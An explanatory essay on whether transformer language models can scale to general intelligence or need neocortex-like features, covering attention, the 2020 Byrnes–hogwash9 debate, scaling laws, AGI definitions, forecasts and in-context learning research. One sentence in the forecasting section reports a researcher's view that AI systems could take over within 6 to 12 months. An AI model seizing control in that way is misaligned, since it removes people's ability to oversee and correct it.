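# Whether transformers can scale to general intelligence or need to be more like the neocortex

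## What is being asked, and what a transformer does

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. It consists of stacked layers, and in each layer every position in a text draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. A team at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of it. Some researchers think that the same design, made larger and trained on more, could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do every kind of intellectual work that people do. Others think the transformer lacks something that the neocortex has, and that general intelligence will need a machine that works more like the neocortex. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain,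 involved in perception, planning and language.

### From text to a prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Its network turns each token into a list of 512 numbers, adds numbers that encode the token's place in the sequence, and passes the lists up through the layers. At the top, it converts the list at the latest position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

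Pre-training applies the same procedure to existing text, where the correct next word is already known. Suppose the text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and the network, given everything before the last word, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.25. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Training then shifts every adjustable number in the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across a large part of the internet and many books.

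Those adjustable numbers are the weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer about OpenAI's models and others. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each input while the weights stay fixed. When a chatbot picks up a made-up word from a conversation and uses it correctly, only its activations have changed, so the word isn't available in a new conversation without that text.

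### Attention

From the list of numbers at each position, an attention layer computes three shorter lists by multiplying with three matrices of weights. These are the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that gets passed along. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the formula is

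$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\,\big)\,V$$

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores. Each score is the dot product of one query with one key, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

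In a simplified version of "the cat left the mat because it was hungry", the word "it" attends only to "cat" and "mat", and each query and key is a list of four numbers. The query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "cat" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "mat" is (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the mixing weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. The position of "it" receives 0.88 of the value at "cat" plus 0.12 of the value at "mat". Training found matrices that produce such scores, without any hand-written rule about pronouns, because they help to predict the next token.

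Dividing by √d keeps training workable. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with the 64-entry queries that Vaswani and colleagues used, a typical raw score would be around 8 in size. At that size, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and its output barely changes when the scores change slightly, which leaves almost no signal for training. Their model also runs eight attention operations side by side in each layer, because a single weighted average blurs together information that should stay separate. After attention, a small network processes each position on its own.

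### Why information moves only upward

Earlier language networks relied on recurrence, repeatedly running the same computation on its own output. They read a text in order, and each step had to wait for the one before. Computing attention weights doesn't require this waiting, as the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so a transformer can train on every position of a text at once. (A mask blocks each position from seeing later ones, which would give the answer away.) Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Giving up recurrence made this speed possible, and the speed is a large part of why scaling transformers up became practical.

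The drawback is that within one forward pass, information moves only upward. Layer 4 uses the output of layer 3 but cannot change what layer 3 computed. If the upper layers arrive at an interpretation that the lower layers handled badly, the lower layers cannot reprocess the input in light of it during that pass. Signals from later or higher stages back to earlier or lower ones are called feedback. The lack of feedback within a pass figures in both the objections that Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, raised in 2020 and theorems on what a network of fixed depth can compute.

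Information can still get from the top layer back to the bottom through the output, because each new token enters at the bottom layer on the next pass. This channel is narrow, since a choice among 37,000 tokens carries at most about 15 bits, whereas the network holds hundreds or thousands of numbers at every position. (Later passes also reread what the layers computed at earlier positions, but each layer still reads only from the layer beneath it.) However, a model can use the channel repeatedly. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before answering and can read in later forward passes. A 30-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of it can base its answer on a sequence of about 30,000 layer computations, compared with 30 for a direct answer. Current models do this routinely. For example, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which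 Google's open Gemma models generate a chain of thought first.

Transformers usually generate one token per pass, but not always. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemma 4, generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and lets each position draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*.

### Words for learning

Few-shot learning means doing a task after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Similarly, a new clerk who sees three invoices filed under the supplier's town might file the fourth the same way without being told. In-context learning is the wider term for any improvement that comes from material in the prompt, including rules or a whole textbook. Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that the system can learn new ones quickly. Pre-training may be a form of meta-learning, since the internet contains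 many tasks.

Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on inputs or tasks that the process behind the training data would never or hardly ever produce. For example, someone who has only driven on the right generalises in this way if they manage to drive in Britain. An input can be new without being out of distribution. Most long sentences and most sums of two ten-digit numbers are new, but the process that produces a text corpus regularly produces things of the same kind. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is often very hard to establish that anything lies outside the distribution, and much of the dispute about particular results is about whether something does.

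An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. When a parent points at a spaniel and says "dog", a toddler takes the word to mean the animal, though it could equally mean the ear, the colour brown or panting. Some human biases appear to be inborn. *Transformer* mentions that newborns only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face.

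Good biases make a learner more sample-efficient, meaning it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. The same article's author qualified for a Florida driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates the human's efficiency, because a teenager has years of experience seeing and moving before the first lesson.

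### The neocortex

The human neocortex is a folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick, with six layers of cells in most places. Its many areas differ in what they connect to and what they respond to, and they form rough hierarchies. In vision, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes responds to simple features such as edges, and later areas respond to shapes, objects and faces. A layer of a transformer is more like an area in this hierarchy than like one of the six layers of tissue. Connections between areas mostly run both ways, so higher areas send signals back down during perception, and activity can circulate several times before a person says or does anything. One influential family of theories holds that the downward signals are predictions. On these theories, the cortex contains generative models, which predict signals from the senses or the output of other models,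 and it keeps or drops each model according to how well it predicts. Connections in the cortex also keep changing with experience throughout life.

A deployed language model mostly lacks that last property. After pre-training, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. At first people judged the answers. More recently developers have added large numbers of tasks whose answers software can check, such as code and mathematics, and Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. Developers then freeze the weights. The standard arrangement doesn't include continual learning, which is lasting learning that continues after training, usually by changing the weights.

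### Several questions in one

"Can transformers scale to general intelligence?" runs together questions that can have different answers.

The question could be about what is possible in the limit, with no bound on size, data or computing power. That version is nearly trivial, because a big enough table of stored answers would pass any finite test. It is more useful to ask whether a transformer can reach general intelligence with resources that somebody could actually obtain. Yet common ways of stating the goal don't mention resources. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" specifies neither a standard set of tasks nor a resource budget, and that people's abilities vary widely with schooling and access to tools. Two people may agree on every fact while one is impressed by what models can do and the other is appalled by how much data they were trained on.

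The answer also depends on what counts as the transformer. The term could mean the bare network, answering in a single forward pass after pre-training, or the network plus reinforcement learning, chain of thought and a harness, which is the software that supplies a model with inputs, memory and tools. Nearly all the impressive recent results come from the larger system, so they are weak evidence about the bare network. Likewise, a failure of the bare network in one pass is weak evidence about what the larger system can do. The additions also make the dispute harder to settle, because chain of thought provides a kind of recurrence and a file of notes that the model can reread provides a kind of lasting memory. If such a system succeeds, the scaling camp can say that transformers were enough, while the neocortex camp can say that engineers had to add back what was missing.

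### Definitions that change the answer

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition doesn't depend on how the system does the tasks or how much text it was trained on, so a transformer that can do them using a notebook and a calculator would qualify.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a more demanding standard for a system's underlying abilities. They require AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they measure this with ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 of 10 points for reasoning on the spot. Both models got zero for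 long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information. A system without that ability can't exceed 90%, so the definition requires continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that they mean human-level AI and do not measure economically valuable know-how, so a system could do a great deal of paid work and still not be AGI by their definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a gap in this definition too, because it leaves open whether good performance on request is enough.

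*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions above on the ground that human cognition isn't general. It recommends instead measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. By that measure, a model that needs a million lifetimes of practice to master every existing profession might do badly. Few-shot learning becomes central evidence, as does sample efficiency, which Hassabis's wording doesn't cover.

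So a frozen transformer with good tools could in principle qualify as generally intelligent under Hassabis's proposal. It would not qualify under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal unless something gave it lasting memory. Under the third proposal, whether it qualified would depend on how quickly it learned things it was never trained on.

### What the strongest systems are made of

A result is evidence about transformers only if a transformer produced it, and outsiders often can't check this for the strongest systems of late 2026. Google is among the more forthcoming developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called "experts", to save computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the previous version's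 card for the architecture of the company's September 2026 model. Following such references back through *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) leads to Gemini 3 Pro, so the Flash models are probably transformers of the same family. These references don't extend to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newer frontier model.

Even Google, which named the architecture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not disclose the model's size or components, so Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave it no credit for disclosing basic model properties. When asked about the computing power used in training, Google replied that such figures, combined with details of the architecture, could give competitors an idea of its approach. Companies have become more secretive overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and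 colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.

Many developers do not disclose the architecture of their strongest models. Judging by their ancestry (the T in GPT stands for "transformer"), those models are very probably still mostly transformers, but there are signs of interest in alternatives. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

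Open models can be examined more closely because their files are published. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* calls the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 a single decoder-only transformer, meaning that it keeps only the half of the 2017 design that generates text. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version with 25.2 billion weights and 30 layers, of which 25 restrict attention to a nearby window of text and 5 attend to everything. It uses about 3.8 billion of its weights for any one token, because each token passes through eight experts out of 128 plus one that all tokens share. This is still recognisably the 2017 design. Some other open models, including Google's earlier RecurrentGemma, mix attention with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text forward. If such a hybrid or a closed model of unknown design succeeds, that supports the claim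 that transformers suffice only if we assume that attention was responsible for the success.

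## The argument of 2020 and who holds each side now

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had been trained only to predict text, but it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. People immediately disagreed about how capable such models could become. Steven Byrnes gave reasons for doubt in a blog post, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), and a commenter called hogwash9 replied with a case for scaling.

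Byrnes wrote that his confidence was very low and that he had almost deleted the post. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it. The post is still worth going through because his current case against large language models reuses several parts of it.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes compared the neocortex to a system for reading handwritten digits that contains ten generative models, one per digit. The system works out how well each model would account for the image and picks the best fit, whereas an ordinary image classifier takes in pixels and puts out a label. On his account, the neocortex does something similar with an enormous collection of models, most of which predict the activity of other models rather than raw sensory signals. Models can be active together if their predictions are compatible, as with "purple" and "jar", but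 "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other. If someone tells you they own a banana blanket, you search for a compatible combination for a second or two and probably settle on a blanket with pictures of bananas.

He listed several advantages of working this way. A search can go on for longer when the first attempt fails, as when you stare at a photograph until the camouflaged animal appears. Forward models are also simpler than backward ones. It's easy to say what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, and much harder to say at a glance which first step leads to a proof. Simpler models should need less data. (A commenter objected that children can tell cats from dogs long before they can draw either. Byrnes replied that the generative part is imagining the cat, not getting it onto paper, but he granted that images were a less obvious case than proofs.)

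Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search through generative models, with each layer doing roughly one round in which the models exchange predictions and revise them. He also believed that GPT-3 had human-like concepts. But a transformer imitates the search only within the range of its training data, whereas a system built to search this way always does so. The transformer could equally well have learned all sorts of unrelated computations, so its inductive biases differ from that system's and it needs more data.

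He drew three conclusions:

- A transformer can't easily acquire a concept that people aren't already using. After reading many texts about quantum capacitance, a future GPT would use the term properly, but Byrnes doubted that one good explanation in the training data would be enough. He accepted that activations adapt quickly to text in the prompt. He thought this would carry a model only a couple of steps beyond familiar concepts, and that going further required a change to the weights.
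- The number of layers limits how long the search can run. If the network simulates the first 100 milliseconds or so of what the neocortex does, it never gets to the rest.
- The imitation should break down in unfamiliar cases and produce odd errors. He was less sure about this one.

He wrote that it felt to him as though general intelligence requires generative models, but that he might be anthropomorphising. Another commenter offered a tighter version of the argument, in which learning from little data means approximating ideal Bayesian reasoning, which requires generative models. GPT-style systems, the commenter argued, never learn the general skill of building such models, so they must learn each one laboriously. The commenter was least certain of this last step, which hogwash9 disputed in a reply.

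### The reply: dynamic weights and meta-learning

The reply started with four concessions: transformers are data-hungry, at least in pre-training; they don't explicitly replicate the neocortex's algorithms, such as "bottom-up feedback on model predictions"; they have extraneous inductive biases that make them less efficient; and scaling *efficiently* to AGI needs a closer approximation of the neocortex, such as hierarchical temporal memory, Jeff Hawkins's theory of how the neocortex learns sequences.

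The phrase "bottom-up feedback" is confusing because "feedback" in the cortex usually means signals travelling down from higher areas. In theories where those downward signals are predictions, the upward signals carry the errors, and hogwash9 probably meant these upward error signals. A transformer in use passes many signals up through its layers, but after training it has no error signal to correct its weights.

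The positive argument in hogwash9's comment concerns attention. In most earlier networks, training fixes the numbers that multiply the activations. In attention, the network computes some of the multipliers from the input, like the 0.88 and 0.12 that "it" assigned to "cat" and "mat" in the earlier example. The comment calls these dynamic weights and builds four steps on them:

- (a) Pre-training pushes the network to set its dynamic weights according to the context, so that the remaining layers can arrive at the right next token.
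- (b) As it gets better at this, it also gets closer to optimal performance on tasks it has never seen. (hogwash9 took this from GPT-3's results and did not derive it.)
- (c) Doing an unseen task from a description in the prompt requires learning that task on the spot.
- (d) This learning works by recognising a similar known task, and it makes later training more sample-efficient, because a model with good few-shot accuracy needs fewer updates to finish learning the task.

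Pre-training would then amount to implicit meta-learning. If few-shot learning and out-of-distribution generalisation kept improving, hogwash9 expected them to scale to general intelligence. But hogwash9 also called the comment's arguments "likely fatally flawed" and admitted not knowing what mechanism would make steps (a) to (d) work.

Steps (c) and (d) look weakest. A model might do an "unseen" task by recognising it as a variant of something in its training data. This involves little learning, and it is more or less what step (d) describes. Step (d) also relies on equating a head start with learning speed. A Spanish speaker needs few lessons to pass a Portuguese exam, but that is little evidence of how quickly they would learn Finnish.

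Byrnes answered that the reply used "weights" and "learning" in two senses. "Weights" normally means the numbers that training finds, and changing those is learning. The reply also used "weights" for any number that multiplies an activation, and counted changes in those numbers as learning too. Byrnes asked why training a 96-layer image network wouldn't count as meta-learning by that standard. The reply needed a further reason to count changes in input-dependent multipliers as learning. A third participant suggested a possible reason. Attention uses the matrix transpose in the forward pass, while networks otherwise use it only when updating their weights, and this could let a network learn or memorise during the pass.

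Byrnes was right about the terminology, but that doesn't settle the empirical question. If a frozen network keeps getting better at a truly new task with each example, much as a learning algorithm would, it seems fair to say that it learns. But it loses what it learned once the prompt is gone. So even if hogwash9's argument is entirely right, it answers Byrnes's point about sample efficiency but not his point about lasting concepts.

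### What the other comments changed

A commenter pointed out that GPT-3 sometimes got a question right if the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through. Byrnes replied that the network might spend 30 layers re-absorbing an idea it had written down, and then have too few left to build on it. The commenter asked about the other 66 layers. Byrnes said he didn't know where the limit was, but that inventing a new gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones. He said that if the transformer had recurrence, "maybe all bets are off". Chain of thought now supplies a form of recurrence, so his argument about layers no longer works as he first stated it. His claim that ideas must get into the weights before a system can build very far on them still stands.

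In a later exchange, the writer Gwern disputed another claim in Byrnes's post, that neural networks need exorbitant computing resources for some computations, such as tree search, the exploration of possible moves that DeepMind's engineers programmed into the game-playing system AlphaZero. Gwern answered that networks can learn to plan, that AlphaZero's network is very strong with no search at all, and that a larger network could replace the search. Another commenter disputed this, citing an experiment in which a related system, MuZero, fell below a strong amateur program at 9×9 Go without its search. Byrnes conceded that his claim had been too broad. He then listed six possible beliefs, from "scale up any neural network unchanged" to "AGI will involve nothing like a neural network", and spread his probability over the middle four. Gwern put himself close to the third, that AGI needs some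 tweaks to existing designs, which was one of those four.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the fullest case for scaling. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on many different tasks. Gwern attributed a weak form to the DeepMind of 2020. In this form, AGI requires finding the right algorithms one by one, roughly matching those of the mammalian brain, but each can be scaled up once found.

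Gwern argues that predicting text well enough would produce intelligence. The average prediction error is measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits, and learning how common each letter is lowers it to about 5. By about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. Knowing whether Janelle is "he" or "she" lowers the average by less than 0.02 bits, and keeping track of who is dead lowers it by far less. A network learns the easy regularities first, so the remaining gap between it and people must come largely from logic, causality and other people's motives. It would have to understand these to predict text as well as people do.

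The argument is hard to fault as a statement about the limit. Gwern himself had never found it convincing, because it might have required more text than exists or models of absurd size. What changed his mind was that the error kept falling on schedule. He used the formula

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where L is the loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) and C is the computation used in training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second for one day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much gives 1.24, which Gwern thought would still fall short of human level. Halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the computation. The curve is very reliable, but it's also very flat.

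### The missing premises

Even if transformers improve with scale, concluding that they will reach general intelligence takes three more assumptions. The improvement has to continue until they get there. The data and computation have to be obtainable, which isn't obvious with an exponent of 0.048. And every ability that general intelligence requires has to improve too. This last assumption seems the most doubtful if loss is the only measure. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on long-term memory in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and making a model larger doesn't let it update weights that are frozen after training.

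The step from "the brain does it this way" to "it must be done this way" also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the theory of the cortex is correct, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories contradict each other. The second is that the feature is what makes the brain intelligent, rather than a way of coping with slow neurons in a small skull. The third is that the feature has no practical substitute. In 2020 Byrnes mentioned a theory that image networks need 50 or more layers to do what the brain does in about five because a recurrent network can be unrolled into a deeper one without recurrence. If that's right, extra layers can replace feedback, and the question is how much more computation they need.

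The brain shows that some physical system can learn as people do from as little data as people get. This is good evidence that something more efficient than current transformers is possible, but much weaker evidence that transformers will fail.

### Where the two sides expect different results

The 2020 positions are loose, but they lead to different expectations about things one can measure:

- Explain an invented concept once, then ask for work that builds on it in many steps. Byrnes's argument implies that performance falls apart after a few steps unless training puts the concept into the weights. If scaling is enough, the number of steps should grow with larger models and longer chains of thought.
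- Give a model more time to think. Byrnes's argument implies that the gains soon run out on problems that need new ideas, even if they continue on familiar ones. On the scaling view they continue on both.
- Move the test away from the training data. If transformers only imitate reasoning, accuracy should drop sharply with distance, and larger models should drop about as sharply as small ones. If they learn general methods, the drop should shrink with scale.
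- Count the examples needed for a new skill. Meta-learning should make broadly trained models approach human efficiency on skills unlike any they have practised. On Byrnes's view a large gap persists.
- Build a network with the feedback or the learning rules of the neocortex and give it the same data and computation as a transformer. If those features matter, its advantage should persist or grow with size. If the scaling hypothesis is right, it should fade.

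The prediction about distance from the training data is only useful if people agree on the distance beforehand. In early 2026, Byrnes attributed language models' success on Olympiad mathematics to the tens of thousands of published problems and the limited number of techniques for solving them. This may well be true, but it would have been more convincing as a prediction. He did make one testable prediction. If he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he thought he would use it better than Anthropic's coding agent, though he wasn't certain.

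### The positions now

Byrnes has become firmer about the conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that he doesn't expect large language models ever to reach superintelligence, no matter what developers add in data, further training or surrounding software. He said he could be wrong and did not defend the belief there. In early 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" as a description of such models' future, saying that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that these models will never match people in certain abilities, above all building new concepts on new concepts for years. He doubts that millions of them, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data, would build up science as humanity did. He also doubts that a model could fix this by training on its own conclusions, because it would lock in its mistakes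 and then reason from them. He granted that he would probably have been surprised by how much current models can do.

His reasons have shifted too. In 2020 he mostly blamed the architecture. In 2025 he attributed the power of language models almost entirely to imitating human text, which he thinks limits them to roughly what people already know. This objection is to the training method and wouldn't apply in the same way to a transformer that learned mainly by trial and error. Developers are moving in that direction by using more reinforcement learning.

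People on the scaling side have also stopped defending the bare transformer. In 2020 Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race towards models 100 times the size, trained on video as well as text and used as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent that practises thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer given in an October 2025 note on the same page is "Roughly, yes."

The publication Transformer reports that several prominent researchers hold views between these two or outside them. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion for systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next rather than words or pixels. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research,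 "just with big computers". David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised over $1 billion for systems that learn from experience without imitating any human data. Demis Hassabis thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and gives a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

These sceptics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. LeCun's designs are loosely inspired by the brain, and Silver's approach comes from a tradition that drew heavily on neuroscience, but neither copies the neocortex. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientifically minded researcher formerly of DeepMind, told Transformer that people may not be better than machines at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. If so, some of what looks like a better learning algorithm is a set of biases suited to faces and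 social life, and copying those biases wouldn't help a machine predict how proteins fold.

### What this means for forecasts

Trends in computing power, investment and test results can help forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive if scaled-up transformers are enough, but are of little use otherwise. Needing a new kind of AI doesn't imply that AGI is far away, though people often conclude that it does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He also expects the new kind of AI to need so little computation that a single gaming graphics card could train it, and to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most.

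The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it matters how new that paradigm must be. His list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s through multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chain of thought in 2024. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, and estimates a chance of about 25% that a new paradigm appears within three to five years. In the simplest version of the law, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *t*/(*a* + *t*) of ending within the next *t* years. For the nine-year-old transformer this gives 3/12, or 25%, within three years. For deep learning it gives 5/21, or 24%, within five. But if the missing idea requires going back to before the multi-layer networks of 1967,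 the chance within five years is 5/64, or about 8%. The rule is crude, and a list of steps that led to today's models leaves out all the ideas that led nowhere. Still, the estimate shows that AGI could arrive quite soon even if it needs a new paradigm.

Suppose existing methods have a 50% chance of being enough for general intelligence, and would reach it within five years if they were. Suppose also that if they weren't, there would be a 25% chance of finding and developing the new paradigm in that time. The chance of general intelligence within five years is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63%. Someone certain that transformers won't be enough would put it at 25%, which is much lower but still too high to ignore.

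Language models might also find the next paradigm themselves. Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a solution to continual learning while doing research, though he doesn't expect this soon. Byrnes expects such models to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries. To argue that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards, he cited the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers with a $1 million prize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved it. One proof doesn't show that a model could invent a new kind of AI, but it does make it harder to maintain that these models are just tools.

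Many forecasters have recently shortened their timelines. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Others remain sceptical. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Gary Marcus recalls offering to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029. Even then, Marcus agreed with Alexander that language models could still improve somewhat, and disputed only whether that would be enough.

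## Few-shot learning in GPT-3 and in small transformers

A model that does a task after seeing a few examples may have learned the task from those examples, or it may have learned it in training and used the examples only to identify which task to do. The meta-learning argument of 2020 depends on models doing a good deal of the former. The two are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody has read all of its training text, but much easier to tell apart in a small transformer trained only on, say, linear functions.

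### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million weights. They posed each task in three ways, without changing the models' weights. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, and the one-shot prompt added one worked example. The few-shot prompt contained as many examples as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in, typically 10 to 100.

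Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues thought this might suggest that larger models are better meta-learners, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy could also widen because larger models are better at recognising which familiar task the examples illustrate.

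The results on individual tasks are more informative. These are GPT-3's scores, in per cent correct:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from inside a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
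| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples add only 7 points on general knowledge, which makes sense because a question about the capital of Peru doesn't help with one about a painter. But they add almost 60 points on turning strings like "t.a!b/l e" into "table". Hardly anyone writes text like that, and Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appears to learn such puzzles at test time, although they couldn't be certain that the training data contained none.

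Even after 100 examples, GPT-3 reversed fewer than 1 in 100 words correctly, although the rule is very simple. This is partly because GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it has to have learned the spelling of each token separately. But the other word puzzles have the same handicap. GPT-3 could use examples to follow some simple rules but not others.

GPT-3's arithmetic is also mixed evidence that it learned a general method. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorised answers can't explain much of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions, written in two common ways, and found only 17. Many wrong answers also lacked a carried 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.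 But accuracy fell more steeply than one would expect from a general method with occasional slips. A method that got each column right 90% of the time would get 81% of two-digit sums right and 59% of five-digit ones (0.9⁵), whereas GPT-3 went from 100% to about 10%.

Brown and colleagues also defined made-up words and asked GPT-3 to use them. Given the definition that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". All five of its sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers didn't retry any prompts. However, this is a fairly easy test, because a model can treat the new word as a synonym for one it already knows. A "Burringo" is a fast car, for example, and a "Gigamuru" is a musical instrument. Learning a language from a grammar book in the prompt would be much harder.

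Brown and colleagues said they were unsure whether GPT-3 was learning skills from scratch or recognising tasks it had met in training. They described these as two ends of a spectrum and suspected that GPT-3's place on it varied by task. They thought translation must be learned in training, whereas tasks with nonsense words or scrambled letters were more likely to be learned from scratch. They used the term "meta-learning" to cover both ends of the spectrum. hogwash9 cited GPT-3's results as evidence of learning on the spot, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

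### Induction heads

Part of the answer comes from looking inside the network. Each of the attention operations in a layer is called an attention head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit of two heads in different layers that continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is "zib mok tav zib", with each nonsense word a single token. If the pattern repeats, "mok" comes next. The circuit finds it like this:

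1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies the token it finds there. The position of "mok" now also carries the information "preceded by zib".
2. In the later layer, the second head (the induction head) works at the final "zib" and produces a query that matches any position preceded by "zib". The key at "mok" fits.
3. The value at "mok" carries the identity of that token to the final position, which makes "mok" more probable as the next token.

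An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its key at "mok" depends on "mok" alone. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could mix in the previous position's key, one-layer models gained the ability too.

The circuit works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it, so no fact memorised in training could help the model predict the repeated tokens. The model learned the procedure in training and gets the content from the prompt, much as someone who already knows how to use a telephone directory can look up a number they haven't memorised. It is therefore better to ask how general the procedures learned in training are than to ask whether few-shot learning is learning or recall.

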